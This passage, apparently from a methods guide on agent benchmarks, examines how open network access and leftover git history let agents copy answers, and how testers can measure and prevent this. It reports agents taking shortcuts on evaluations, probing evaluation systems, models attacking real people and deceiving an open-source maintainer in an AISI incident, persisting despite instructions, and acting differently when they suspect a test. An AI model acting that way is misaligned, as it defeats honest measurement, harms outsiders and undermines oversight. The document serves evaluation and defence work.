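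The published results can't separate these explanations. Someone would have to run Opus 4.6 on one set of images, with both prompts in both harnesses, to tell them apart. Until then, the effect of access on this model's score is somewhere between almost nothing and about seven points, depending on the setup, and an average of the two results wouldn't describe either setup.

### Why retrieval rates overstate the inflation

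Jain's audit makes Opus 4.8 look much more dependent on retrieved fixes than the score comparison does. The audit found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55 of its 87.1 points. If the model could have solved none of those tasks alone, its sealed score would have been about 32%, but it was 73.0%.

Let R be the points from successful runs that retrieved the fix, p the share of those points that the model would have earned without it, and H the net loss from sealing on all other tasks. Then

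fall in score = R(1 − p) + H

Here R is 54.9 and the fall is 14.1. If nothing else changed, H is zero and p is 1 − 14.1/54.9, or about 0.74. Opus 4.8 would therefore have fixed the bug in about three quarters of its retrieved successes without looking up the fix.

The estimate depends on the assumption about H, because sealing can also remove legitimate help such as documentation. If lost documentation accounted for 4 of the 14.1 points, p would rise to about 0.82. If the auditor made mistakes and only 50% of the successes had retrieved the fix, p would be about 0.68. In both cases, the retrieval rate is far larger than the inflation.

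The share of successes with a retrieved answer that a model would have achieved anyway, p, probably varies a great deal. For Qwen3-Coder Next on the public containers, Gupta and colleagues put leakage at 18.11 percentage points, and removing the later commits lowered its score by 14.36 points. The same calculation gives a p of only about 0.2, perhaps because this weaker model was less able to solve the tasks without help. The leakage measure counts only successful runs in which the agent displayed the exact commit containing the fix, so the true R and p are probably higher. But p would reach 0.74 only if nearly all of the model's successes involved a retrieved answer.

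The measure counts only runs that display the fixing commit, so it can also understate the effect on the score. An agent may instead learn the fix from a neighbouring commit or by comparing two branches, and neither would count. Opus 4.6 displayed the fixing commit in successful runs on 4.67% of tasks, and its score fell by 6.87 points. GPT-5.4 did so on 5.33% of tasks, but its score fell by only 3.32 points, so neither figure can substitute for the other.

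Retrieval in an open test can make a model look cheaper as well as more capable. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) gives a gap of 21.48 points between GLM-5.2's baseline score and its score with measures against such shortcuts. Vaughan points out that an agent that copies a patch with a few commands uses far fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, than one that explores the code and tests a repair.

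### Studies that found little or no copying

Some testers have looked for copied answers and found very few. In 2025, CAISI searched its logs with an automated tool, and people checked every successful case that the tool flagged. On SWE-bench Verified, five models had each attempted 498 tasks once with internet access. Of those 2,490 runs, only two succeeded by reading a newer version of the code, both by OpenAI's o3. In some runs, Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits in the repository's history, but never at the fix for its task.

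CAISI also examined Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. In each one, the contestant must break into a system or study some files to find a secret string called a flag. Competitors often publish their solutions, and agents can find them online. GPT-5 solved challenges this way three times and o3 once. The number of attempts per challenge varied between models, so these counts can't be converted directly into changes in score. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. It also found that failed attempts at shortcuts were much more common than successful ones.

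*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studied whether instruction files improve coding agents' work. The researchers let four agents use the web on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 newer ones, and removed the commit history from the newer tasks. Less than 1% of the agents' tool calls used the web, and the researchers checked manually and found no case of an agent looking up the answer. The paper doesn't say how many of the about 4,000 runs in the main comparison they read.

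These findings are consistent with the large falls elsewhere, which occurred in different models. Gloaguen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, among others. When Gupta and colleagues removed the later commits, Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 0.05 points and GPT-5.2's by 0.57. Both studies suggest that these models rarely benefited from the answers available to them.

Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often, but notes that GPT models don't show the same increase. Gupta and colleagues' results also varied by model. Opus 4.5 lost 0.88 points and its successor, Opus 4.6, lost 6.87, but neither of the two Gemini models lost anything. A tester therefore can't infer a model's behaviour from its age or general ability.

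In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran describes how Superconductor, which makes a shared workspace for programmers and coding agents, audited its own benchmark. The company built ten tasks from its own merged pull requests and ran them with 38 combinations of model, settings and harness. Agents retrieved the original solution in 49 of the 339 runs. They reused it directly in 32 of these and relied on it without copying in the other 17.

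Rajendhran had considered the problem uncommon until Superconductor tested Grok 4.5, which showed signs of it in 20 of 30 runs. An audit that ended just before that model would have made open access look fairly harmless. After Superconductor removed the later history and blocked GitHub, the leading combination, Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting in Cursor's harness, fell from first place to eighth. Ten tasks are too few to give a stable ranking, so some of the movement may be chance. Superconductor also sells benchmarks of this kind, which gives it a commercial interest in the result.

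### Prohibited shortcuts in security tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a broader range of behaviour in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers security tests where a model must find a flag hidden in a simulated environment. These tasks require hacking, but only of certain systems and under stated rules. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as an unintended shortcut and it either breaks the rules or falls outside the task's scope. As in NIST's account, the label doesn't imply bad faith.

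An automated monitor searched the transcripts and found attempts to cheat in some runs of every model AISI tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts.

| Model | Runs with an attempted shortcut |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
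| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. It found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training details matter more.

AISI's rates are far higher than CAISI's, but AISI counted attempts, while CAISI's figures for copied solutions count only successes. AISI also counted shortcuts that have little to do with the internet. Some models searched online for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the task or probed the evaluation software for the answer. Blocking web access would stop the searches but not necessarily the other shortcuts.

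The rates also don't measure how much AISI's published scores are inflated. AISI reviews the transcripts behind those scores by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected them. A tester without the staff to do this would have less reason to trust its scores. AISI also says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models.

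Asking the model afterwards can't reliably replace reviewing the record. Models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also a poor guide. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of the cases where it cheated, because it decides for itself when to write any.

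An open internet connection can put systems at risk as well as scores. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The agent wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it might have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the connection was deliberately open because AISI wants to know what models can do under permissive conditions.

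### Analysing paired runs

Testers can measure how much access matters for their own benchmark by running each task both with the network open and with it sealed. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did this with tasks that ask an agent to program the rules of a video game. The comparison covered the 23 tasks set inside larger game projects, 20 of which came from public code, and five combinations of model and harness. Four of the five retrieved the original project's source code, and all four scored higher in the open runs. The researchers read a selection of the transcripts and found agents reusing the code directly.

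The direction of the result is plausible, but the size is hard to trust. With only 23 tasks, each is worth more than four points. When Che and colleagues repeated the full set of 72 tasks three times with three of their configurations, the scores had a standard deviation of about four points, and variation would normally be larger on a smaller set. Also, only the sealed runs had a prompt saying that there was no internet access and that the agent should work from the local files. This could have changed how the agent approached the task, apart from the effect of the seal.

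To analyse such an experiment, a tester should match the results task by task. Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks once in each condition, with these invented results:

| | Solved when sealed | Not solved when sealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved when open** | 340 | 40 |
| **Not solved when open** | 12 | 108 |

The open score is 380 out of 500, or 76.0%, and the sealed score is 352 out of 500, or 70.4%. Only the 52 tasks with different results contribute to the gap. If b is the number solved only when open, c the number solved only when sealed, and n the number of tasks, then

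gap = (b − c)/n = (40 − 12)/500 = 5.6 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(52 − 28²/500)/500 ≈ 1.4 points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 2.8 to 8.4 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks would double the standard error to 2.8 points and widen the interval to about 0.1 to 11.1. Matching the tasks removes the variation caused by some being harder than others.

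Less access probably didn't help the agent on the 12 tasks it solved only when sealed. Agents' results vary between runs, and the agent may have been luckier on the second attempt. Similar luck will account for some of the 40 tasks it solved only with open access, so not all 40 can be counted as copied answers. The tester has to read the transcripts to find which ones were copied.

The same formula shows why small experiments provide little evidence. If an agent solved 4 of 23 tasks only in the open environment and 1 only in the sealed one, the gap would be 13 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, which is compatible with no effect.

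Running each task several times in each condition reduces the noise. For each task, the tester subtracts the sealed success rate from the open success rate. The average of these differences is the gap, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Five attempts at each of 500 tasks should count as 500 independent observations, not as 2,500, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results.

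## Deciding how much network access a test should allow

A paired experiment can show how much network access changes a score, but which of the two scores to use depends on what the tester wants to claim. A company choosing an agent to maintain its private code needs to know how well the agent repairs bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know what a criminal could do with the agent and a normal internet connection. The tester should therefore decide how much access to allow before building any containers or network filters.

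The tester can start by writing the claim the test is meant to support as one sentence that includes its conditions, such as "this agent can fix bugs in unfamiliar Python projects, given the code and the bug report". The tester then lists the sources a competent person doing that work could consult, and marks every one that contains or might contain the answer. The agent should have access to the unmarked sources where practical, but not to the marked ones unless the claimed ability includes finding the answer there.

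Whether a site is safe to allow depends on the task. The manual for a programming language is harmless in almost any bug-fixing test, but a project's own manual may describe the fix if the maintainers updated it after fixing the bug. GitHub has the source code of libraries that the agent might reasonably want to read, but it also has the merged pull request that contains the fix. When a site has both useful material and the answer, the tester can copy the useful material into the sandbox and block the site.

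### Four access settings

| Setting | What the agent can reach | Claim it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Files in the sandbox | The agent can do the work from the supplied material | A missing manual or package can cause a failure that has little to do with ability |
| Packages only | Listed package registries | The agent can also choose and install software | A registry may carry a later release with the bug fixed |
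| Allowlist | Registries and named sites | The agent can do the work with the usual references | The list may omit something useful or include a site that has the answer |
| Open web | Any public site | The agent can search for information and judge it | The agent may copy answers, the sites change, and the agent can affect outsiders |

An agent without network access can still use manuals and packages if the tester puts them in the container beforehand. Part of the apparent disadvantage of a closed test comes from things the tester forgot to include.

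Cursor's strict harness enforced the packages-only setting with a proxy, a server that passes on permitted requests. Jain describes this proxy as a best-effort control.

An allowlist limits which sites the agent can reach, but if it includes a forum or a code-hosting site where anyone can post, the tester doesn't control what the agent may find there. Such sites may also let the agent post, so the tester has to decide separately whether the agent may send material out or only read.

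### What a closed test can miss

Programmers and security specialists look things up all the time. When CAISI reviewed transcripts of its agents attempting security challenges, it found that the agents read documentation and "cheat sheets" for unfamiliar software. In cryptography challenges they used FactorDB, a public database of numbers and their known factors. A human contestant would do the same. Without the database, an agent that understood the puzzle might still fail because it couldn't factorise the number in time.

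A closed test can also distort a ranking by favouring models that have memorised the relevant libraries over models that are good at reading a manual. The latter may be just as useful to someone whose agents will have the manual.

Understating a model's ability matters most when the test is meant to show whether the model is dangerous, because the developer may release it without the necessary safeguards. Understating a coding assistant's ability may lead someone to buy the wrong product, which is less serious. AISI gave this reason for testing models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, since it wanted conditions like those of a capable human attacker. CAISI likewise accepts that full access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure the "ceiling" of a model's capabilities.

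How to interpret a success or failure therefore depends on the agent's network access. An agent that breaks into a simulated network offline could probably do it online too, so an offline success is good evidence of danger. An offline failure is weak evidence of safety, because the agent may have lacked only a tool it could have downloaded. When the agent has access to the open web, a failure is more informative, but a success is less informative because the agent may have copied a solution. There are exceptions, because online material can mislead an agent, as the out-of-date Wikipedia sentence did in the question about the tea billionaire.

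Suppose an agent solves 12 of 40 security challenges offline and 19 with web access. The transcripts show that it copied a published walkthrough in 3 of the 19. An attacker would find no walkthrough for a real company's network, so those three successes can't count in full, though the agent might have solved some of them without help. A score that reflects the agent's danger would therefore be between 16 and 19. Leaving chance variation aside, the offline score of 12 is too low by at least four challenges.

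Another argument for realism is that a model may recognise an artificial setting as a test and behave differently. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave several models simulated hacking tasks that let them attack people outside the exercise. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of one part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 attacked less than earlier Anthropic models, and the researchers think this was partly because it suspected its conduct was being tested.

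This is a serious problem for tests of what a model chooses to do. It probably matters less for tests of what a model can do, such as repairing a bug, because a model that suspects a test usually still has reason to try. Opening the network removes only some of the clues that a model is being tested. In a separate experiment, AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and blocked all outside connections except those to language models. The agent still worked out AISI's name, the full name of the person running it, and a timeline of AISI's research. Jain adds that a task borrowed from an old public repository can itself reveal that the model is being tested.

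A closed environment can include much of what makes a test realistic. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved away from public hacking challenges because they were too simple and rarely included the monitoring that a real defender would have. AISI built its own cyber ranges instead, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. These added a mix of operating systems, more realistic network layouts and defensive tools, none of which needs a live internet connection. There is therefore a strong case for giving agents manuals and software, but a weaker one for giving them the whole web unless the task involves searching it.

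### How testers have chosen

CAISI keeps agents fully offline on coding tasks but lets them install packages and use approved domains on security tasks. It bases the choice on how often agents use the internet for legitimate and unwanted purposes, and on how much each use affects the result.

The coding rule can be justified even though CAISI found only two copied fixes in 2,490 runs on SWE-bench Verified, because network access probably brought little benefit. Agents used it most often to install packages, which a tester can do in advance. Closing the network would interfere more with security tasks, where looking things up is a larger part of the work.

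CAISI plans to keep monitoring which sites models try to reach, in case the rules need to change. If refused requests show that many agents tried to open the same manual, the tester can add it to the allowlist or put a copy in the container.

The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, made the same choice for coding tasks, barring agents from using web-retrieval tools in tests on SWE-bench Verified and a set of Java bugs. The agents therefore could not open the links to other issues or images in some bug reports, but the team judged that the risk of leaked answers outweighed the loss of this context.

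That is reasonable when the aim is to compare models, because every model loses the same links. It works less well for measuring what share of real bugs an agent can fix, since a linked screenshot may contain the only copy of an error message. A tester can avoid much of the loss by saving the linked pages, checking that they don't contain the answer and supplying them with the task. Removing a web tool doesn't necessarily cut off network access, because an agent with a command line can often download a page without it.

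### Using answers that nobody has published

Some testers avoid the trade-off by choosing tasks whose answers aren't online. Jain prefers tests built from non-public repositories, such as Cursor's CursorBench, because agents can then use their tools as they would in real work. No public pull request contains the fix, so the tester has much less reason to block the web.

VEX-Bench gets a similar benefit from public code by having experts write new answers. Its agents need the web to look up the security hole in question, as human analysts do. They could find the public pull requests the cases came from, but whether the maintainers merged a request doesn't reveal the answer, since they often decide on grounds such as compatibility. Shi and colleagues also checked the pull requests and found no meaningful evidence that they exposed the answers.

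New answers take work and can be wrong. Labelling the 75 VEX-Bench cases once would take one person about 37 hours, not counting review. At least one other annotator reviewed each label in the main phase, and nearly 12% of the initial labels needed revision or discussion. A merged bug fix with working tests is usually a more reliable standard than an expert's judgement.

One drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't inspect them or rerun the test. The tasks may also leak, because an agent with open network access can paste part of one into a search engine or a public site. The tester may therefore have to restrict what the agent sends, even when nothing it could read would spoil the result.

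### AISI's July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber-range test. The test compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour and reviewed all of them. In 10 runs, it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including some against real people and organisations.

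Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it reported that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

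By these counts, Mythos 5 acted outside its remit in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login credential that another company's agent had left in public. Open web access put outsiders at risk and also damaged the measurement, because material from one run became an undeclared input to the next. Starting each run in a fresh container couldn't prevent this.

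AISI had opened the connection on purpose, partly so that agents could download tools. Its virtual machines kept the agents away from its other internal systems, and no agent broke out. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network. Because the developers' safety filters were also disabled, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" (Willison, 2026). AISI says it had accepted this risk with earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

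AISI also gave the agents no explicit rules for using the internet. According to OpenAI, the task prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI counts the missing rules as one of several contributing factors. Another was a mistake in some prompts that led agents to believe there was no permitted way to finish the task. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, since some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

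A clear rule would probably have helped, but might not have been enough. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the most serious case with simulated responses, so nothing reached the real internet. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its earlier transcript with a summary. The researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The researchers note that testers would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where it might work better.

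The replays also weaken the argument that live internet access makes an agent treat its situation as real. During the original incident, Mythos 5 was dealing with real people but described them as simulated. In the replays, it often gave invalid reasons for the same conclusion. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because there was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files.

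AISI paused its riskiest security tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work after tightening internet controls and adding monitoring during runs. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other tests, and it now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

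If agents need the internet only to download tools, allowing access only to listed package registries and tool sites would meet that need with much less risk. A fixed list can't include everything a resourceful attacker might find, so some claims about danger will still require testing with wider access. Before granting wider access, the tester should consider what the agent could do to other people as well as what it could read. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends working out in advance how agents could misuse their tools, permissions and network access.

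### Telling the agent the truth about its access

An agent's instructions should match its actual network access. If a tester wrongly tells an agent that it has no internet connection, the agent may reasonably conclude that every system it can reach is part of the exercise. OpenAI reports that this happened in tests by the security company Irregular, where a model attacked a real website after a configuration error left the network open. Anthropic found three incidents in which its own prompts contained the same false statement.

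An agent that doesn't know the network is closed may waste many of its turns retrying downloads, and a tester could mistake the resulting failure for a lack of skill.

Rules about how agents may use the network need the same care. For CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes, CAISI used to forbid looking up public exploits or "additional vulnerability details". Taken literally, this could stop agents from downloading the vulnerable program's source code. CAISI considered such downloads reasonable because human researchers often do the same. The new rule explicitly allows agents to download and inspect the source code, but not to look up analyses of the hole or code that exploits it. For Cybench, the instructions were too loose, as CAISI had never told agents that they couldn't search for published solutions.

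Vague rules can change how models rank. If two models are equally skilled but only one obeys an overbroad ban literally, that model will score lower. CAISI therefore recommends stating every rule the tester intends to enforce and no others. It also found that clearer rules reduced false alarms when it used AI models to review transcripts.

For a packages-only test, the instruction might be: "You can install packages from PyPI and npm. All other outside connections will fail. Do not try to get around this restriction." Detailed rules may make a model more likely to suspect that it is being tested, but they needn't look artificial, since employers also give staff rules about network use.

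An instruction can't replace a technical restriction, as the 3 replays in 25 show, and the Australian guidance warns against relying on prompts alone. The tester also needs a policy for violations. CAISI suggests reviewing transcripts and discarding the affected runs if violations are rare, or building the check into the grading if they are common. The CodeArts team built a check into its grading to enforce a ban on two commands that display a repository's history. Where it couldn't disable the commands, it marked successful runs that used them as failures. This rule is simple to enforce, but it also penalises an agent that used the commands only to read old, harmless commits.

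### Three worked decisions

| | Fixing a historical bug | Security exercise | Market research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The agent can repair unfamiliar Python code, given the project and a bug report | The agent can break into a simulated company network with common tools and references | The agent can find, compare and summarise current public information about a market |
| **What a person could consult** | Manuals, earlier commits, pages linked in the report | Tool manuals, vulnerability databases, software packages | Company reports, official statistics, news, price lists |
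| **Sources with the answer** | The merged pull request, later commits and releases, public copies of the project | Published walkthroughs of the exercise | The benchmark's answers and grading notes |
| **Access** | No network, with packages, manuals and checked copies of linked pages in the container | Package registries and an allowlist of reference sites | Open web for reading, with known answer pages blocked |
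| **What to tell the agent** | All outside connections will fail | Which sites work, which simulated systems it may attack, and that everything else is off limits | It may read public pages, but may not create accounts, contact anyone or buy anything |
| **What the score leaves open** | How well the agent works with a search engine | What an attacker could do with the whole internet | Whether the agent would do as well after the web changes |

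The right amount of network access can depend on what the score is meant to show. A maintainer who just wants old bugs closed may be glad if the agent finds an existing fix and applies it correctly. In a test for that purpose, searching the web is part of the job and the merged pull request is a legitimate source. The score would then measure how well the agent clears a backlog, but it would be a poor guide to how well the agent handles new bugs.

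In the security exercise, public code that exploits known holes is the difficult entry to decide on. Real attackers use it, so it belongs on the allowlist if the claim is about what they could achieve against an ordinary company. If the claim is that the agent can write an exploit itself, the code contains the answer and the tester should block it, as CAISI does for CVE-Bench. A tester who needs to know what the whole internet would add can begin with the allowlist and study the refused requests. If they show that the list is limiting the agent, the tester has a specific reason to allow more access and can add live monitoring first.

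The market-research task needs the web because finding sources is most of the work. Suppose the agent has to estimate annual sales of electric cargo bikes in Germany and name the largest manufacturers. If it finds a trade association's report with the sales figure, it has done what a human analyst would do, provided it checks the date and what the figure includes. Copying the benchmark's own answer would not show that the agent can do this research, so the tester should block pages that contain it. If the tester needs to repeat the test exactly, saved copies of web pages could replace the live web, but the agent could then find only the saved pages.

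## Preparing the task files: fixing versions and removing answers

Once a tester has decided what an agent may reach, the files in the sandbox have to match that decision. The preparation goes in this order:

1. List every input, including the base image, operating-system packages, programming-language packages, source code, data files and tests.
2. Fix each input by its hash, or by a date where no hash is available.
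3. Install everything the task needs while the network is open.
4. Close the network.
5. Delete whatever reveals the answer.
6. Grade the reference solution, which should pass, and an empty submission, which should fail.

Deletion comes after installation because installing software can bring the answer back, for example by adding a newer copy of the project under repair.

### Fixing versions by hash or date

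SWE-bench's original build instructions generally didn't fix package versions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs public AI benchmarks, found this in 2025 when it built containers for the benchmark. One Django task accepts version 3.3.2 or later of the asgiref package, so the result depends on which versions exist on the day of the build. If a package has moved or disappeared, the build fails.

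Epoch AI published its finished images so that other testers could download them instead of rebuilding them. But it labelled every image "latest", so a careful tester would also record each image's hash. A saved image doesn't help someone who has to rebuild it, perhaps to repair one task without changing anything else.

*EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is a benchmark of 41 security bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Two earlier security benchmarks had become hard to rebuild faithfully as their dependencies changed, and a changed dependency can make a bug behave differently or stop an attack from working. To make rebuilding possible, Lee and Brumley fixed the base image by its hash and took operating-system packages from a single date in a Debian archive that keeps past versions. They also pinned V8's source code, its build tools and every library on its dependency list to the date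 of the original experiment. Someone who rebuilds a container years later should get the versions that were current on that day.

Fixing versions by date is a weaker guarantee than fixing them by hash, because it relies on the archive to keep supplying the same files. A tester can detect changes by recording the hashes of the files installed from the dated archive.

Fixing software versions to any date makes a test easier to repeat, but a date after the bug fix can give away the answer. In Jain's jq task, the installed copy of jq was newer than the fix, and fixing that version by hash would have kept the newer copy in every run. Any installed copy of the project under repair should therefore date from before the fix, while unrelated tools can be newer.

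Old versions cause their own problems. Some SWE-bench tasks date from 2015 and use version 10 of pip, Python's package installer. In that version, setting the "no cache" option to 1 crashes the program, and setting it to 0 turns the cache off. Epoch AI's engineer lost a day to this problem.

### Installing software before closing the network

Nix allows network access only in steps that fetch declared files, and a tester can restrict access the same way when preparing a container. Finding all the downloads is difficult because some tools fetch extra files the first time they run. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark on replacing vulnerable packages in real projects, blocks GitHub during the test. Some of its projects use the build tool Gradle, which normally downloads part of itself from GitHub, so the testers put those files in the image beforehand.

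Running the project's tests once with the network disabled will expose many missing files. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 16 of the 500 tasks don't run reliably on its systems, typically because tests need the network or package versions conflict. Epoch AI currently leaves these tasks out and scores the other 484.

Leaving out tasks is reasonable if the tester reports it. A model that solved all 484 and would have failed all 16 would gain 3.2 points from the exclusion. The real effect is probably much smaller, since agents had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once. But OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so their percentages don't refer to quite the same test.

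The choice of packages can also affect what the test measures. *Super Library Agent* (2026), a study of agents that write shared code for several applications, installed 27 general packages, blocked network access and listed the packages in the prompt. It warns that a framework that already implements a research paper's method would give the agent the code it was supposed to write.

### How git keeps later commits

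Epoch AI reproduces the script that prepared SWE-bench's repositories. The script copied each project with its full history, reset it to the commit before the fix and removed the link to GitHub. The visible files were then correct, but the fix could still be in the Git history inside the container.

The reason is how git, the program that records a project's history, stores commits. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that each commit is a stored object that has its own hash and points to a snapshot of the files and to the commits before it. Branches and tags are references, or names that point to commits, so moving or deleting one doesn't delete the commit.

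Suppose a project has four commits, A, B, C and D, in that order, and C fixes the bug. The tester resets the main branch from D to B. The working files change to match B, but C and D stay in git's storage, and an agent may be able to reach them in several ways:

- **Another branch** may still point to D, and D points back to C.
- **A tag** may do the same. If the maintainers labelled D as version 2.0, the label is still there.
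- **The reflog**, git's record of where each reference used to point, may contain D's hash.
- **Unreferenced objects** remain even after the tester has removed the branch, the tag and the log entry. Git normally keeps them for a grace period, and its repair commands can list them.

To remove C and D, the tester has to delete every reference that leads to them, clear the reflog, and then tell git to delete unreferenced objects immediately. The order matters because git won't delete anything still in the reflog.

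### The flaw in SWE-bench

When Epoch AI published its images in July 2025, it warned that a model might reach later commits through tags or unreferenced objects. Epoch thought this was unlikely to be a problem yet but could become one with future models.

Later that year, Jacob Kahn reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents were exploiting the flaw. In one transcript quoted on Hacker News, an agent working on an old version of pytest, a testing tool, noted that the bug was already fixed in later versions and decided to apply the same fix.

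SWE-bench's maintainers replied in that discussion that they had believed their existing code already removed later history. They said that only recent models had exploited the mistake, and only in a small fraction of runs. Another commenter pointed out that this claim rested on a quick preliminary search, and that the maintainers had no automatic way to check old transcripts. CAISI found that none of its five models had copied a fix from the history, which gives the maintainers some support but doesn't rule out copying by other models.

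According to Jain, the maintainers removed later commits from new images in 2025 and did further cleanup in early 2026. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, confirms the flaw and says its developers switched to the newest images. Testers who kept old copies, as Cursor did, still had the problem.

Other benchmarks had the same problem, including SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined an Ansible task from version 1.0 of SWE-Bench Pro and found that the container held 692 references and that the fix was reachable. The researchers work at Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark.

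Luo and colleagues also audited successful runs for deliberate exploitation that affected the grade. On 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 had passed, they confirmed such exploitation on 24% of tasks for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Fable 5. Two newer models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had rates of 11% and 0% on somewhat different sets of tasks. Most of the drop came from less copying from git history. The researchers don't attribute the drop to better behaviour, because access to the history and the network varied between the runs.

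The Ansible task also shows how a tester can repair the wrong thing. Its configuration named the fixing commit in a field that the test harness never used, so deleting the field would have changed nothing. The repairs that worked replaced the container image given to the agent with one that had a single reference and no copy of the fix.

### Pruning later history or starting again

Testers can repair a repository by pruning it, which deletes later commits and keeps earlier ones, or by discarding the whole history and making the current files the only commit.

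Superconductor prunes the repository's history but keeps everything up to the starting commit, so agents can still read older changes as a programmer would. Cursor replaces the history with a single commit and restores the original for scoring. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) also uses a single artificial commit for its SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| | Prune later commits | Start with one commit |
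|---|---|---|
| **What the agent can read** | Current files and earlier changes | Current files only |
| **Legitimate uses lost** | Few, though deleting all tags also removes old release names | Finding when and why a line changed, or which change introduced a bug |
| **Easiest mistake** | Missing a reference or leaving unreferenced objects | Breaking software that works out its version number from git tags |
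| **What to check** | Every remaining commit is the starting commit or one of its ancestors | Only one commit exists |

When pruning, a tester should follow the links between commits rather than their dates. Suppose a programmer writes a fix on 3 May and the maintainers merge it on 20 May, while the task starts from a commit made on 10 May. Deleting every commit dated after 10 May would leave the fix in place, but keeping only the starting commit and its ancestors would remove it.

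There is little evidence on how much agents lose without older git history. *SWE-Master* (2026), a report on training a coding agent, found that scores fell slightly when the agent could use git commands. But throughout training, its developers had blocked attempts to extract solutions with git, and they suggest that the agent never learned to use the commands well. An agent with more practice might benefit from them.

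A single commit is the safer choice for comparing models on self-contained bugs, because it is easier to check. Pruning makes more sense if the score is meant to measure how well an agent maintains an existing project, since reading old changes is part of that work. A tester who is unsure can run a sample of tasks both ways.

### Copies of the answer outside the history

Cleaning the git repository doesn't remove copies of the project elsewhere on the disk. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, reports that a model copied the required code from a folder of build output. In FeatureBench, a test of adding features to software, the model recovered the missing code from a parallel source directory and then repaired the import errors. The fix was to delete both kinds of copy, along with installed versions of the target projects.

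A Python library can be present both in the working folder and among the installed packages, and if the installed copy is newer, it may contain the fix. This copy is easy to miss because the tester may have installed it for a good reason. CAISI saw OpenAI's o3 try to make the tests load a newer installed version instead of the code it was supposed to repair. This never worked, but an agent can still read the newer version and copy from it.

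Hidden tests can also remain in compiled form after their files are deleted, because Python often saves a compiled version of code it has run, called bytecode. *Same Model, Different Harness* removed both the test files and their bytecode from its FeatureBench tasks and supplied the tests only for scoring. In its SWE-bench Verified images, it also hid package caches, login credentials and stray patch files.

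In the simplest leak, CAISI found that agents had read the solution to a Cybench challenge in the task's configuration file, which someone had accidentally left accessible to them. A tester can avoid many such leaks by starting with an empty folder and copying in only the files the agent needs. This is safer than deleting secrets from a full copy, which requires the tester to think of every place they might be.

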